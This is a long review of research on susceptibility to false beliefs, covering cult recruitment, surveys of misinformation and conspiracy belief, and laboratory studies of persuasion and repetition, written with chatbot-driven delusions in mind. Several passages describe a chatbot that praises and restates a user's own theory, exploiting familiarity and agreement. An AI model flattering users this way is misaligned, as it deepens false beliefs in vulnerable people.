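As with fraud, the middle-class profile may reflect exposure rather than susceptibility. Margaret Singer, a psychologist who supported the brainwashing theory, said that cults recruited near college campuses and schools, outside counselling centres, in the suburbs, and in airports and stations where they might find young people on holiday (Education Week, 1982).

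Some movements also needed particular kinds of people. A commune that sent members out to raise funds all day had good reason to prefer young adults without children. Groups that sold self-development courses needed customers who could pay, and their members were more often in their thirties or early forties.

Singer thought that susceptibility differed too. She argued that pupils at private schools were easier to recruit because they knew fewer people and had less experience of being conned by their classmates. Her conjecture runs against the usual assumption about disadvantage, but comparing the sizes of two kinds of school does not establish it.

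Barker chose a control group whose backgrounds resembled the members', which makes differences in mood or ideals easier to see but hides any effect of class. The comparison between guests who joined and guests who went home is more useful, since both groups had met the same influence. The differences that Sexton mentions from this comparison concern ideals, not class or schooling. The class profile therefore shows that education and a comfortable home did not prevent people from joining, but it does not show that they made joining more likely.

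### The Peoples Temple and Aum Shinrikyo

Many members of the Peoples Temple, by contrast, were Black and working-class. More than 900 of its followers died in November 1978 at Jonestown, its settlement in Guyana, most of them by cyanide. Barker describes the Temple as one of the few new movements of the period, along with Rastafarianism, with a significant proportion of socially disadvantaged members. Many of the Branch Davidians, most of whom died after the FBI stormed their compound at Waco, Texas, in 1993, were also Black and poor.

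Nearly 300 of the Jonestown dead, about a third, were under 17, and another 200, more than a fifth, were over 65. Few of the children can have decided for themselves to join. The Peoples Temple campaigned for racial equality and ran care homes, so it offered more to poor and elderly people than did a movement that promised students a spiritual adventure. Different cults attract different kinds of people depending on what they offer, as loan scams and investment scams do.

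In Japan, many of the new religions that grew up after the war appealed to housewives and to less educated people from the lower middle class. Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, belonged to a later wave and seems to have appealed disproportionately to the young and well educated. Susumu Shimazono, whose work Barker summarises, notes that the older movements dealt with practical troubles such as poverty, illness and family conflict. The newer ones were more concerned with transforming and controlling one's mind and body.

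Aum is famous for its scientifically trained members, some of whom made the sarin. Their membership shows that a scientific education does not always prevent someone from joining such a group. But a movement that wants to make chemical weapons will promote its chemists, so their prominence is weak evidence of how often scientists joined. Members also did not necessarily accept everything the leaders believed. According to Barker, the vast majority of ordinary members had no idea that the leaders were planning the attack.

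The Unification Church had a milder form of this gap between membership and belief. Sexton reports that 18% of its American members did not realise it was Moon's church until after they had joined. Membership is therefore an imperfect measure of how many people have adopted a false belief, especially early on.

### Turning points and relationships

In the best-known account of conversion, timing matters a great deal. John Lofland and Rodney Stark developed it in the 1960s from the life histories of early Unification Church members on the American West Coast. Greil and Rudy set out its seven steps in *What Have We Learned from Process Models*. The future convert feels lasting tension, tends to look for religious solutions to problems and comes to identify as a seeker. The person then meets the group at a turning point and forms a bond with one or more members. Ties to people outside the group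 are weak or absent, and intensive contact with members completes the conversion.

Lofland and Stark built this sequence from the lives of converts, so it does not show how many people went through the early steps and never joined. Barker found the same fault in much of the research that followed. One team explained membership by the search for a family and for security, rebellion, idealism, a wish for adventure, dead-end jobs and other factors. Barker remarked that with so many reasons to join, it becomes hard to understand why every young adult is not a member.

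Recent clinical writing still emphasizes timing. *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* (2026) attributes joining an abusive group to a combination of situational vulnerabilities, such as a life transition, a personal crisis, family conflict or a lack of support, and an initial offer of warmth and shared purpose. It also mentions a tendency towards emotional dependency, which is closer to a lasting trait, but it rejects the idea that everyone who joins was already ill. People usually join in small steps, such as an introductory meeting, then a more intensive seminar, then a residential stay, and each step makes the next seem less drastic.

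Barker describes a woman she calls Amy who followed this path. Amy was well educated and came from a privileged family. In her early twenties she wanted to get away from an overbearing father but did not feel ready to live independently. She was not looking for a group to join when she saw an advertisement for yoga classes. She took one class and then more, came to admire the organisation's schools for orphans, and eventually moved in. "At that time I'd have followed anyone who gave me attention", she told Barker. She later went to prison for her part in an attempted hijacking.

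A friend inside the group introduces its ideas and makes them more credible, while friends outside can object. Researchers long held that people joined mainly through others they already knew. Lewis (2014) disputes this in *Social Networks and Conversion*, using data from several movements. Existing friendships were not always the main first point of contact, and the pattern changed as a movement developed. Amy's first contact with her group was likewise through an advertisement. But a bond formed after the first meeting may matter just as much as an existing one.

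Loneliness is a less general explanation for joining than it may seem. *Scholars, Sects and Sanghas, I* surveyed 327 people in ten Asian-based meditation groups in the United States, most of them upper-middle-class, and found that the need to belong was only a moderately important reason for joining. These were mainstream groups, and a demanding commune might attract lonelier people. Isolation can also result from membership. Amy's group cut her off from her family and old friends, and it separated members who became too close to one another. A psychologist who met her a few years later might have concluded that isolation had led her to join. Isolation could likewise be a cause or a result of heavy chatbot use.

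### What former members and patients can show

Much of the evidence for brainwashing came from former members, especially those who had been deprogrammed. Their accounts are valuable evidence of what happened inside a group but a poor guide to who joins. Several studies that Barker reviewed found that deprogrammed members condemned their old movements much more strongly than people who had left on their own. Accounts of conversion also become more selective with time.

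Of 1,000 workshop guests, a study of former members could reach at most the 60 or so who joined and left, and a study of current members the 40 who stayed. Neither would include the 900 who went home. A clinic would see even fewer people, since it treats only former members who seek help. If half of its patients had been depressed before joining, it could be because depression makes people join, because depressed members suffer more afterwards, or because people with a history of depression are more willing to see a psychiatrist. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how common depression was among the 900.

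Whether someone joins a cult depends on timing and relationships as well as lasting traits. Of all the findings about cults, this is the most likely to apply to chatbots. Several kinds of evidence support it, including Barker's comparison with non-members, and it does not depend on there being a recruiter or a fixed doctrine. It also means a person's susceptibility can change within a year while their schooling and social class stay the same.

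Knowing that someone was at a turning point would still not be a good way to predict whether they would convert. At the end of the 1970s, a great many British people in their twenties were unhappy for a while or unsure what they wanted from life, but only a few hundred people in Britain belonged to Moon's church.

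## Conspiracy belief and misinformation: large surveys and meta-analyses

Most studies of fraud and cults start from people who have met a swindler or a recruiter. Misinformation researchers can show the same headlines to everyone in samples as large as tens of thousands of people. Surveys of conspiracy belief can be just as large, but they measure beliefs that people already hold, so prior exposure to conspiracy theories still affects the results.

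### Telling true headlines from false ones

*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled the raw data from 31 American experiments. The 11,561 participants made 256,337 judgments about whether a headline was true or false, and 68% of their answers were right.

People can avoid believing false headlines either by being good at telling true from false or by calling nearly everything false. Suppose a test has ten true and ten false headlines. Someone who answers "false" every time rejects all the false headlines, while a careful reader who gets eight of each kind right accepts two false ones. If only the false headlines were scored, the first person would rank higher. Sultan and colleagues therefore estimated discrimination (the ability to tell true from false) separately from response bias (a general tendency to answer "true" or "false"). They cite research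 in which training seemed to help people spot misinformation but had only made them more inclined to call any headline false.

The method assumes that each headline gives the reader some impression of how true it is, and that the reader answers "true" when this impression passes a threshold. Discrimination, d, is the distance between the average impressions that true and false headlines make, measured in standard deviations. A reader with no response bias has a threshold halfway between the two averages and gets a share Φ(d/2) of the answers right, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average d was 1.19, which gives 72%. (The observed figure was lower because people and headlines vary around the average.)

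The table below applies this formula to each trait's estimated effect, holding the other traits constant. For analytic thinking, age and education, it compares people one standard deviation below the average with people one standard deviation above it.

| Comparison | Difference in d | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Less and more analytic thinkers | 0.66 | 67% and 78% |
| Republicans and Democrats | 0.42 | 68% and 75% |
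| People aged about 26 and about 57 | 0.38 | 69% and 75% |
| Less and more educated people | 0.07 | 72% and 73% |
| Men and women | 0.01 | 72% and 72% |

The experiments measured analytic thinking with short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Analytic thinking's place at the top of the table is open to dispute. Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues tested 2,622 Americans in *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes* and found that partisanship and bias towards one's own side explained susceptibility better than analytic thinking did.

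The result for age contradicts the common belief that older people are easier to fool, at least for headlines. Earlier research reviewed by Sultan and colleagues found that older people visit more unreliable news sites and share more false stories, but seeing or sharing a story is different from believing it. The older people who join online studies may also be more comfortable with the internet than most people their age.

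More educated participants leaned slightly towards answering "true". The title of the Max Planck Society's public summary of the research, *Educated but easily fooled?*, makes this sound worse than it was. A lean of that size would raise the chance of calling a doubtful headline true from 30% to 34%. It also made educated people more accurate about true headlines, though less accurate about false ones.

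Familiarity had a far larger effect. In the six experiments that asked whether participants had seen a headline before, familiarity would raise a 30% chance of answering "true" to 69%. Agreement with the reader's politics would raise it to 41%. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, adds that people more readily believe false statements when believing them would make them happy. When a chatbot repeats a user's own theory back with praise, the theory is both familiar and welcome. But reading a headline takes seconds, and nobody in these experiments held a conversation.

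### Why an international test found that education helps

A larger study, described by Dolan (2025) in *Gen Z and conservatives show higher misinformation susceptibility, large-scale study finds*, reached a different conclusion about education. In the study, 66,242 people in 24 countries took the Misinformation Susceptibility Test on a public website. The test mixes ten real headlines from politically neutral outlets with ten fakes written by AI. People with more formal education consistently scored higher than those with a high-school education or less. Younger people and conservatives did worse, as in the American experiments. Dolan calls the association with education strong but gives no figure for it, and in a sample this large even a small difference would be easy to detect.

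Differences between countries probably do not explain the disagreement, because the pattern generally held among Americans alone. Response bias is also unlikely to explain it, because half of the twenty headlines are real, so a person who gives the same answer to all of them gets ten right.

The two studies' different adjustments seem a better explanation. Sultan and colleagues compared more and less educated people who had the same analytic-thinking scores. If schooling improves people's judgment by making them more analytic, this comparison leaves out that benefit. The international study, as Dolan describes it, had no measure of analytic thinking to adjust for.

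The way Sultan and colleagues coded education may also have hidden a difference. They had to fit answers to different questions from many experiments into three levels: secondary school or less, undergraduate, and graduate. Four of the 31 experiments had not recorded education, so the researchers filled in the average. The international study, by contrast, asked everyone the same question about education.

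The studies also used different headlines and participants. The American experiments took their false headlines mainly from fact-checking organisations, so most had already circulated, whereas the test's false headlines were new. Education might help more with one kind than the other. The American studies recruited largely through crowdsourcing platforms, while visitors to the test's website had often heard about it through the press or social media. People who seek out such a test are probably more interested in misinformation than others with the same schooling, which could make the education gap larger or smaller than in the population.

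The two studies' results may also be closer than they look, because both are compatible with a small benefit from education. The American estimate had a 95% credible interval from 0.00 to 0.13, and the top of that range would mean that less educated people got about 71% of answers right and more educated people about 73%.

Other research is similarly divided. In *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world*, a 2020 study of five countries, education made almost no difference, though educated people were slightly more susceptible overall. *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia*, a 2026 review, found no demographic profile consistently associated with susceptibility. But *Online Health Misinformation Susceptibility Increases Health Risk Behaviors and Vaccine Hesitancy*, a 2026 Greek study, cites evidence that less education, lower socioeconomic status and depressive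 symptoms are risk factors.

### Education, income and conspiracy belief

Disadvantage predicts conspiracy belief more consistently. For *The sociodemographic correlates of conspiracism*, Enders, Klofstad and colleagues (2024) asked 2,021 Americans about 39 conspiracy theories, on subjects from the assassination of John F. Kennedy to COVID-19. The average correlation with belief was −0.10 for education, −0.10 for income and −0.16 for age, so less educated, poorer and younger people tended to believe more. In surveys of 26,416 people in 20 other countries, covering 11 theories, the average correlation was −0.09 for education and −0.05 for age.

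A correlation of −0.10 means that 47% of the more educated half of the population are in the more conspiratorial half, compared with 53% of the less educated half. The correlation does not seem to be weak mainly because of noise in answers to single questions, though such noise does weaken correlations. Enders and colleagues also used a four-question scale of conspiracy thinking in nine American surveys between 2012 and 2022, and the average correlation with education was again −0.10.

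For some theories the gap is much wider. *Irrational Beliefs about COVID-19*, a scoping review, cites a survey of 9,654 American adults about a theory of the pandemic's origins or purpose. Almost half of those with a high-school education or less thought it was probably or definitely true, compared with 38% of people with some college, 28% of those with a bachelor's degree and 15% of those with postgraduate training. But in the Romanian survey in the same review, more educated people were more likely to believe in COVID-19 conspiracies. A researcher who looked at only one of these surveys could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about education from someone who looked at only the other.

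The effect of education also differs between groups. Among Black Americans in the survey of 39 theories, those with a college degree believed nearly four more theories than those without one. Enders and colleagues point out that groups that have suffered discrimination, and in some cases real conspiracies, have more reason to suspect powerful people. Education could make people more aware of that history, but the survey did not test this explanation.

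Van Prooijen (2017), in *Why Education Predicts Decreased Belief in Conspiracy Theories*, examined what links education to conspiracy belief. The first sample was more than 4,000 readers of a Dutch popular science journal, according to the British Psychological Society. Less educated readers had more faith in simple solutions to complex problems, felt more powerless and placed themselves in a lower social class, and each of these differences accounted for part of the gap in belief between them and more educated readers. In a second, nationally representative sample, faith in simple solutions and powerlessness again accounted for part of the gap, but perceived class did not. Analytic thinking accounted for the part associated with faith in simple solutions.

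These explanations come from statistical analysis of survey answers, so they can't establish that education caused the differences. Still, powerlessness deserves attention because schooling is only one influence on it. A graduate who loses a job or a court case may feel as powerless as anyone else.

Findings on income are less settled. When Enders and colleagues adjusted each trait for the others, income and age remained the most consistent predictors, and education had fewer significant effects. *Belief in science-related conspiracy theories is not just a matter of knowledge* (2025) likewise reports that studies that find an effect of class or income almost always find more belief among poorer people. But in a small Romanian sample in *Differential Associations of Authoritarian Submission and Traditionalism with Fake-News Detection* (2026), less educated people believed more, and income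 made no significant difference.

A few experiments suggest that circumstances can affect belief directly. *Is there anything good about conspiracy beliefs?* (2025) describes research in which imagining a very unequal society led people to endorse more conspiracy theories. In another study, people waiting to take an exam were more inclined to believe conspiracy theories about Jewish people than people waiting to hear a lecture. Waiting for an exam is a situational vulnerability that students from any background might experience.

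### Distrust, threat and paranoia

Psychological traits usually correlate more strongly with conspiracy belief than education or income does. *The Conspiratorial Mind* (Bowes, Costello and Tasimi, 2023) combined 170 studies, with 158,473 participants in total. The table below shows some of its results beside the American averages from Enders and colleagues. The last column gives the chance that a person in the more belief-prone half of the population on that trait is also in the more conspiratorial half.

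| Trait | Correlation with conspiracy belief | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Less education | 0.10 | 53% |
| Lower income | 0.10 | 53% |
| Younger age | 0.16 | 55% |
| Lower need for cognition | 0.14 | 54% |
| Lower measured or self-rated intelligence | 0.16 | 55% |
| Depression | 0.16 | 55% |
| Anxiety | 0.19 | 56% |
| Less trust | 0.26 | 58% |
| Powerlessness | 0.28 | 59% |
| Paranoia | 0.34 | 61% |
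| Schizotypy | 0.38 | 62% |
| Belief that the world is dangerous | 0.39 | 63% |

Need for cognition, the tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking, predicts belief only slightly better than education does. Schizotypy is a tendency towards odd beliefs and unusual experiences, and its milder forms are common among healthy people. The broad personality traits psychologists measure most often, such as extraversion and openness, had almost no relationship with conspiracy belief.

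The results for paranoia and schizotypy support part of the usual assumption about mental illness. A separate 2022 meta-analysis that Bowes and colleagues summarise also found correlations of 0.34 and 0.30. Depression and anxiety are much weaker predictors, so "mentally ill" is too broad a description of the people at risk. Even paranoia is a limited predictor, since about 39% of the more paranoid half of the population are in the less conspiratorial half.

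Some of the psychological correlations are probably inflated because the questionnaires for psychological traits and conspiracy belief overlap in content. Someone who agrees that other people are plotting against them has come close to agreeing that secret groups control events. The strongest correlation in the meta-analysis, 0.56, was with seeing other groups as a threat, which is part of many conspiracy theories. A question about years of schooling doesn't overlap with conspiracy belief in this way.

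The same problem arises when researchers add attitudes to a statistical model. In *Populist attitudes and belief in conspiracy theories* (2025), age, education and sex together explained 4.3% of the variation in belief. Adding three populist attitudes, including hostility to elites, raised this to 21%, and education no longer had a significant effect. In the Romanian sample, age, gender, education and income explained 11.6%, and adding a scale of authoritarian attitudes raised this to 34.7%. Attitudes predict belief better than social position does, but social position may act partly through them. If less schooling makes people more hostile to elites, and this hostility makes them believe conspiracy theories, then education affects belief even when the model finds no significant effect for it.

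Robson, Martire and colleagues (2026), in *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart*, applied the distinction between discrimination and response bias to conspiracy theories. They asked people to rate 16 unverified claims and 16 conspiracies that, like Watergate, are now part of the official record. In their second study, of 663 people, the ability to tell the two kinds apart correlated at 0.37 with trust in experts, −0.41 with a general tendency to see conspiracies, 0.02 with education and 0.00 with perceived social status.

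About three-quarters of these participants had some tertiary education, so the study could not easily detect an effect of having little schooling. Its comparison of believers and sceptics is more informative. On a test of scientific reasoning, people who could tell the two kinds of claim apart averaged 7.7 out of 11, those who tended to believe everything averaged 5.6, and those who tended to reject everything averaged 6.2. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. Some people who seem resistant to false beliefs may reject unfamiliar claims without weighing them.

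Psychological questionnaires also leave much unexplained. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, measured 15 traits and asked people to judge statements about politics and COVID-19 vaccines. Reflective and open-minded people were better at telling true from false. But a readiness to accept claims in general and a bias towards one's own side had no robust relationship with any of the traits, though both accounted for considerable differences in how much misinformation people believed. A chatbot that agrees with whatever the user proposes could plausibly exploit either tendency, so a personality questionnaire might miss some of the people most open to its influence.

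### What questionnaires and online panels miss

*Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* notes that survey participants can easily recognise a question about a conspiracy theory and may give the answer that makes them look sensible. If educated people are more aware of the stigma attached to conspiracy beliefs, surveys will exaggerate the difference that education makes. Correcting for this would require another measure of what people believe.

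Many correlations also come mainly from differences among people who reject the theories, because average belief in specific conspiracy theories is often low, as van Prooijen (2023) points out in *Just dead, not alive*. Suppose most graduates call a theory "definitely false" and most people who left school early call it "probably false". Education would then correlate with belief even if both groups had the same number of convinced believers. The convinced believers matter most for research on delusional spirals.

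The choice of survey panel can affect results as much as the traits under study. In the American headline experiments, people recruited through MTurk, a marketplace for small online jobs, told true headlines from false ones better than people recruited through Lucid, a supplier of survey participants. The difference in d was 0.60, more than eight times the estimate for education. The gap may reflect how carefully people read the questions or how often they had done similar tasks.

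Panels that include few people with little schooling understate the effect of education. If the correlation were −0.20 in the whole population, it would be about −0.10 in a panel whose members' education varied only half as much. Bowes and colleagues combined studies that mostly had mainly college-educated participants. Enders and colleagues reduced this problem by matching their American samples to the census on education and income. However, people who left school at 16 and regularly fill in online surveys may not be typical of others who left at that age.

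Survey panels leave out people without internet access, people who cannot read the language well and many who are seriously ill. Sultan and colleagues also limited their analysis to healthy adults. The correlations for paranoia and schizotypy come mostly from community and student samples, so they describe how milder symptoms relate to belief in people well enough to complete a questionnaire, and may not apply to someone in the middle of a psychotic episode.

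## Reasoning and persuasion in the laboratory

In most of these surveys, educated people hold slightly fewer false beliefs than others, or about as many. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why education does not protect people more, and some imply that clever people are at greater risk. Laboratory experiments can test these explanations because researchers control what people read and how often. However, the researchers usually measure intelligence, skill with numbers or a habit of reflection rather than schooling. Educated people tend to score higher on all of these, but the results are only indirect evidence about education.

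### Taking in a message and yielding to it

In the 1960s the social psychologist William McGuire divided persuasion into reception (taking a message in) and yielding (accepting it). Intelligent people are better at following and remembering an argument, so reception should rise with intelligence. They are also better at finding its flaws, so yielding should fall. The chance that a message influences someone is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they yield once they have received it.

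Suppose people of low, medium and high ability have a 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 chance, respectively, of taking in a fairly difficult message, and a 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 chance of being persuaded by it if they do. In the top row of the table, the message is most likely to persuade the medium-ability group. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Message | Low ability | Middling ability | High ability |
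|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly difficult | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| Simple enough for nearly everyone to follow | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| Difficult, with flaws that ability does not help anyone spot | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |

In McGuire's account, ability protects people from a simple message, but the most able people are most at risk of being misled by a difficult message with well-hidden flaws, because they are the most likely to understand it. The account's main weakness is that it can fit almost any pattern of results unless researchers measure reception separately from yielding.

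*Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability*, a 1992 meta-analysis by Rhodes and Wood, found that people with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than people with low or high self-esteem, as predicted. More intelligent people, however, were harder to influence. McGuire's reasoning shows how intelligence could fail to protect someone, but the evidence suggests that it usually did protect people from the messages psychologists used.

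A chatbot can explain a claim at whatever level the user prefers and answer questions about it, which should bring most conversations closer to the middle row of the table. Reception is hardly an obstacle when the theory was the user's own idea. On McGuire's account, able users should then be safer than others if they look harder for flaws, but the other explanations give reasons to doubt that they do.

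### The bias blind spot

People tend to think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, described well-known errors of thinking to people and asked how prone they and others were to each. One was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls a person's estimate towards it. Participants with higher cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as other participants', and if anything larger, as did those who scored high on need for cognition.

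Journalists have sometimes turned this into a claim that clever people are more biased. A LessWrong post, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, criticises Jonah Lehrer for doing so in "Why smart people are stupid". The post points out that West and colleagues twice state that more able people are less prone to most biases.

This fact also makes the blind spot harder to measure. Suppose the average person makes a certain error on five problems out of ten, and an able person makes it on two. If the able person accurately reports being less prone to the error than others, the questionnaire will count that report as a blind spot. West and colleagues partly address this problem by also testing people for the biases themselves. People who claimed to be less biased than others generally did no better on these tests, so their confidence was mostly unjustified.

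But people without a blind spot did no better. Knowing they were as biased as everyone else apparently did not prevent their errors, so the blind spot is unlikely to cause such errors directly. It could still make a person less willing to ask for a second opinion, which would matter in a long conversation with a chatbot, but West and colleagues' experiments did not test this.

### Motivated reasoning

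Motivated reasoning means reasoning towards a conclusion one wants to reach. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues think it explains why Americans remain divided over questions such as climate change and gun control. One voter's opinion has no effect on the climate, but an opinion that offends friends and colleagues can do that voter a lot of harm. It may therefore be in a person's interest to believe what their group believes. If so, people who are good at reasoning should be especially good at defending their group's position, and the best reasoners on each side should disagree the most.

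Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this on 1,111 American adults. Participants took a test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to use numbers in reasoning. They then read about an experiment and judged what its results showed. In one version, the experiment concerned a cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
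|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

About 75% of people who used the cream got better (223 of 298), against 84% of those who did not (107 of 128). Only comparing these rates gives the right answer. The raw counts make the cream seem to work, because far more of its users got better than got worse, and more people got better with it than without it. These counts are misleading because many more people used the cream than did not. Across the whole study, 59% of participants got their problem wrong.

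Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, with one column for falling crime and one for rising crime. Kahan and colleagues varied the column headings at random, so the correct answer was sometimes that the ban was associated with less crime and sometimes with more. Liberal Democrats would tend to welcome the first answer and conservative Republicans the second.

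On the skin cream problem, numerate people did much better than others, and politics made no meaningful difference. On the handgun problem, people did better when the correct answer suited their politics. This advantage was 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy scores (three right answers out of nine) and 45 points among those with high scores (seven out of nine), so numeracy seemed to have made people more partisan.

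Kahan and colleagues' estimates also show how the gap widened. When the correct answer suited their politics, highly numerate conservatives were 21 points more likely to find it than less numerate conservatives, and the difference among liberals was 32 points. When the correct answer was unwelcome, numeracy improved accuracy by only 3 points among conservatives and 11 among liberals, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Highly numerate people disagreed more because they were better at finding welcome answers, though they were no worse than others at finding unwelcome ones. Averaged over both kinds of answer, highly numerate conservatives were about 12 points more accurate than less numerate conservatives, and the difference among liberals was about 22 points.

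#### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Even this limited result has mostly failed to replicate. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists ten independent replications, of which one succeeded (in Australia), six failed and three had mixed results. One of the six failures, a Swedish version about refugees and crime, suggested that numeracy made people less biased. Another, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), tested 1,114 participants and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans on any of its problems about the pandemic.

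Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters replied that some of the failures might be due to small samples that did not represent ordinary Americans. To meet this objection, Stagnaro and colleagues tested 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel that one of the original researchers had confirmed was suitable. They used the same numbers as the original experiment and added four topics: health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

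Politics again affected the answers. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their side. But the same increase in numeracy raised accuracy by 11.1 points for welcome answers and 11.0 points for unwelcome ones. On gun control, the topic of the original experiment, the pattern was reversed. Less numerate people were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, compared with only 2 points for more numerate people. If Stagnaro and colleagues divided participants evenly among the topics, only about 470 people saw each one, so this reversal could be due to chance and is much less certain than the overall result.

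Tappin, Pennycook and Rand had raised a different objection two years earlier, in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*. In most experiments, liberals and conservatives differ both in their loyalties and in what they already believe about the facts, so the results cannot separate the effects of the two. Someone who has read that gun bans reduce crime has a reason to doubt a table that shows the opposite, whatever their political loyalties. When Tappin and colleagues adjusted for prior beliefs in three studies, political identity still affected people's reasoning, but not more strongly among the more sophisticated. The influence of prior beliefs did tend to grow with sophistication.

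Giving weight to prior beliefs is often sensible. A doctor who reads that a well-tested drug is useless should suspect the new study before giving up on the drug. But relying on prior beliefs could be dangerous for an able person when those beliefs are wrong. Stagnaro and colleagues also tested whether numeracy changes the influence of prior beliefs. People were 6 points more accurate when the answer matched what they already believed, and numeracy made no significant difference to this advantage.

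#### Too much reasoning or too little

In *Lazy, Not Biased* (2019), Pennycook and Rand concluded that people believe fake news mostly because they do not stop to think, which is nearly the opposite of Kahan's view. They asked people to judge real and fake political headlines and measured their analytic thinking with puzzles. People who did well on the puzzles were better at telling real headlines from fake ones, even when the headlines favoured their own party. If reflective people mainly used their skill to defend their own side, they should have been more willing to believe fake news that favoured it.

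In Sultan and colleagues' pooled experiments, analytic thinkers judged headlines more accurately, which supports this view. But those experiments also contain some of the best remaining evidence for motivated reasoning, because analytic thinkers had a stronger tendency to call politically welcome headlines true. A person can be better than most at recognising false headlines and still be too ready to believe the ones that suit them. Puzzle scores are also only correlated with accuracy. Reflective people may be more accurate because they know more about the news, in which case slowing down would help others less than Pennycook and Rand's explanation implies.

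### Repetition

Repeating a statement makes people more likely to believe it. In a classic experiment described in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (2026), Hasher and colleagues asked people to rate the truth of trivia statements in several sessions. People gave higher ratings to repeated statements than to those they saw once, whether or not the statements were true. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024), the usual explanation for this illusory truth effect is that people process familiar statements more easily and take that ease as a sign of truth. The paper found that repetition increased belief in climate-skeptical claims even among people who accepted climate science.

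The illusory truth effect is modest but reliable. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies with negative results had gone unpublished, they put the effect at 0.37 standard deviations. At that size, a repeated statement has about a 60% chance of being rated truer than a comparable new one. Researchers have found the effect in five-year-olds and 80-year-olds, and in both clinical and healthy groups.

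Intelligence seems to make no difference to how much repetition increases belief. *Investigating the robustness of the illusory truth effect across individual differences* (2020) reports seven studies, which between them measured cognitive ability, preference for intuitive or analytic thinking, and desire for definite answers. Repetition increased belief in all seven, and none of these traits changed how much. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (2026), reflective people gave statements lower truth ratings overall, but repetition did not raise their ratings significantly less than other people's.

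#### Whether knowledge helps

Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015) that repetition made people rate false statements as truer even when they knew the correct answer. One such statement was that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots, and a separate test checked whether people could correctly name the kilt.

Fazio and colleagues explained this with a model in which people respond to a statement's ease before they consult their memory. Let F be the chance that ease settles the matter, K the chance that a person retrieves the relevant fact, and G the chance of guessing "true" if neither happens. If ease comes first, the chance of calling a false statement true is

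F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

If knowledge comes first, ease matters only when memory fails, and the chance is

(1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

The table shows what this means in an invented case in which G is 0.5 and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3.

| False statement | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Reader has no relevant knowledge (K = 0), either model | 55% | 65% |
| Reader knows the subject well (K = 0.9), ease first | 14.5% | 33.5% |
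| Reader knows the subject well (K = 0.9), knowledge first | 5.5% | 6.5% |

Repetition can more than double a knowledgeable reader's chance of accepting a falsehood if the reader relies first on how easy the claim is to process, but it has almost no effect if they rely first on what they know.

Fazio and colleagues found that the ease-first model fitted their data better. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges this conclusion. Its revised knowledge-first model allows for the likelihood that people find it harder to recognise a falsehood than to confirm a truth. With this change, neither model fitted the existing data clearly better. The paper also reports two new experiments with 324 people, using material chosen to separate the models, including obviously implausible false statements. The knowledge-first model did better in these experiments. Ye and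 colleagues likewise note that repetition does not reliably increase belief in extremely implausible statements.

Firm knowledge of the particular subject therefore probably protects people, though general intelligence does not. But it may not protect someone who believes they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help. A physicist knows that saris are not Scottish, but nobody already knows a fact that settles whether a new theory is true. Each reply that restates the theory could therefore make it seem more credible, as in the first row of the table. A chatbot usually also adds new arguments, which the trivia experiments did not include.

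What people do when they first see a claim also matters. Ye and colleagues found that the effect was smaller when participants had to judge whether a statement was true the first time they saw it. *When false claims are repeated, we start to believe they are true* (Warren, 2019) describes research in which people resisted the effect better when they used their own knowledge to check claims, as a fact-checker would. A person with little schooling who is suspicious of the chatbot may be more likely to do this than an educated person who is enjoying the conversation.

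### Lack of protection and added risk

These experiments are much stronger evidence that education gives limited protection than that it makes people more susceptible. Researchers have found several times that repetition shifts able people's beliefs as much as everyone else's, which is enough to show that ability doesn't protect against it. To show that ability adds to the risk, they would have to find that able people's beliefs shift more towards falsehood under the same influence. In Kahan and colleagues' experiment, the most famous evidence for added risk, numerate participants were at least as accurate as the rest, and the partisan gap that made the experiment famous has mostly failed to replicate.

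The blind spot has held up better as a finding about how people of high ability see themselves, but its link to mistaken beliefs is weak. McGuire's two steps are still useful for thinking about why a difficult argument might fool an expert but not a novice who doesn't understand it. However, Rhodes and Wood's evidence suggests that intelligence protects against persuasion.

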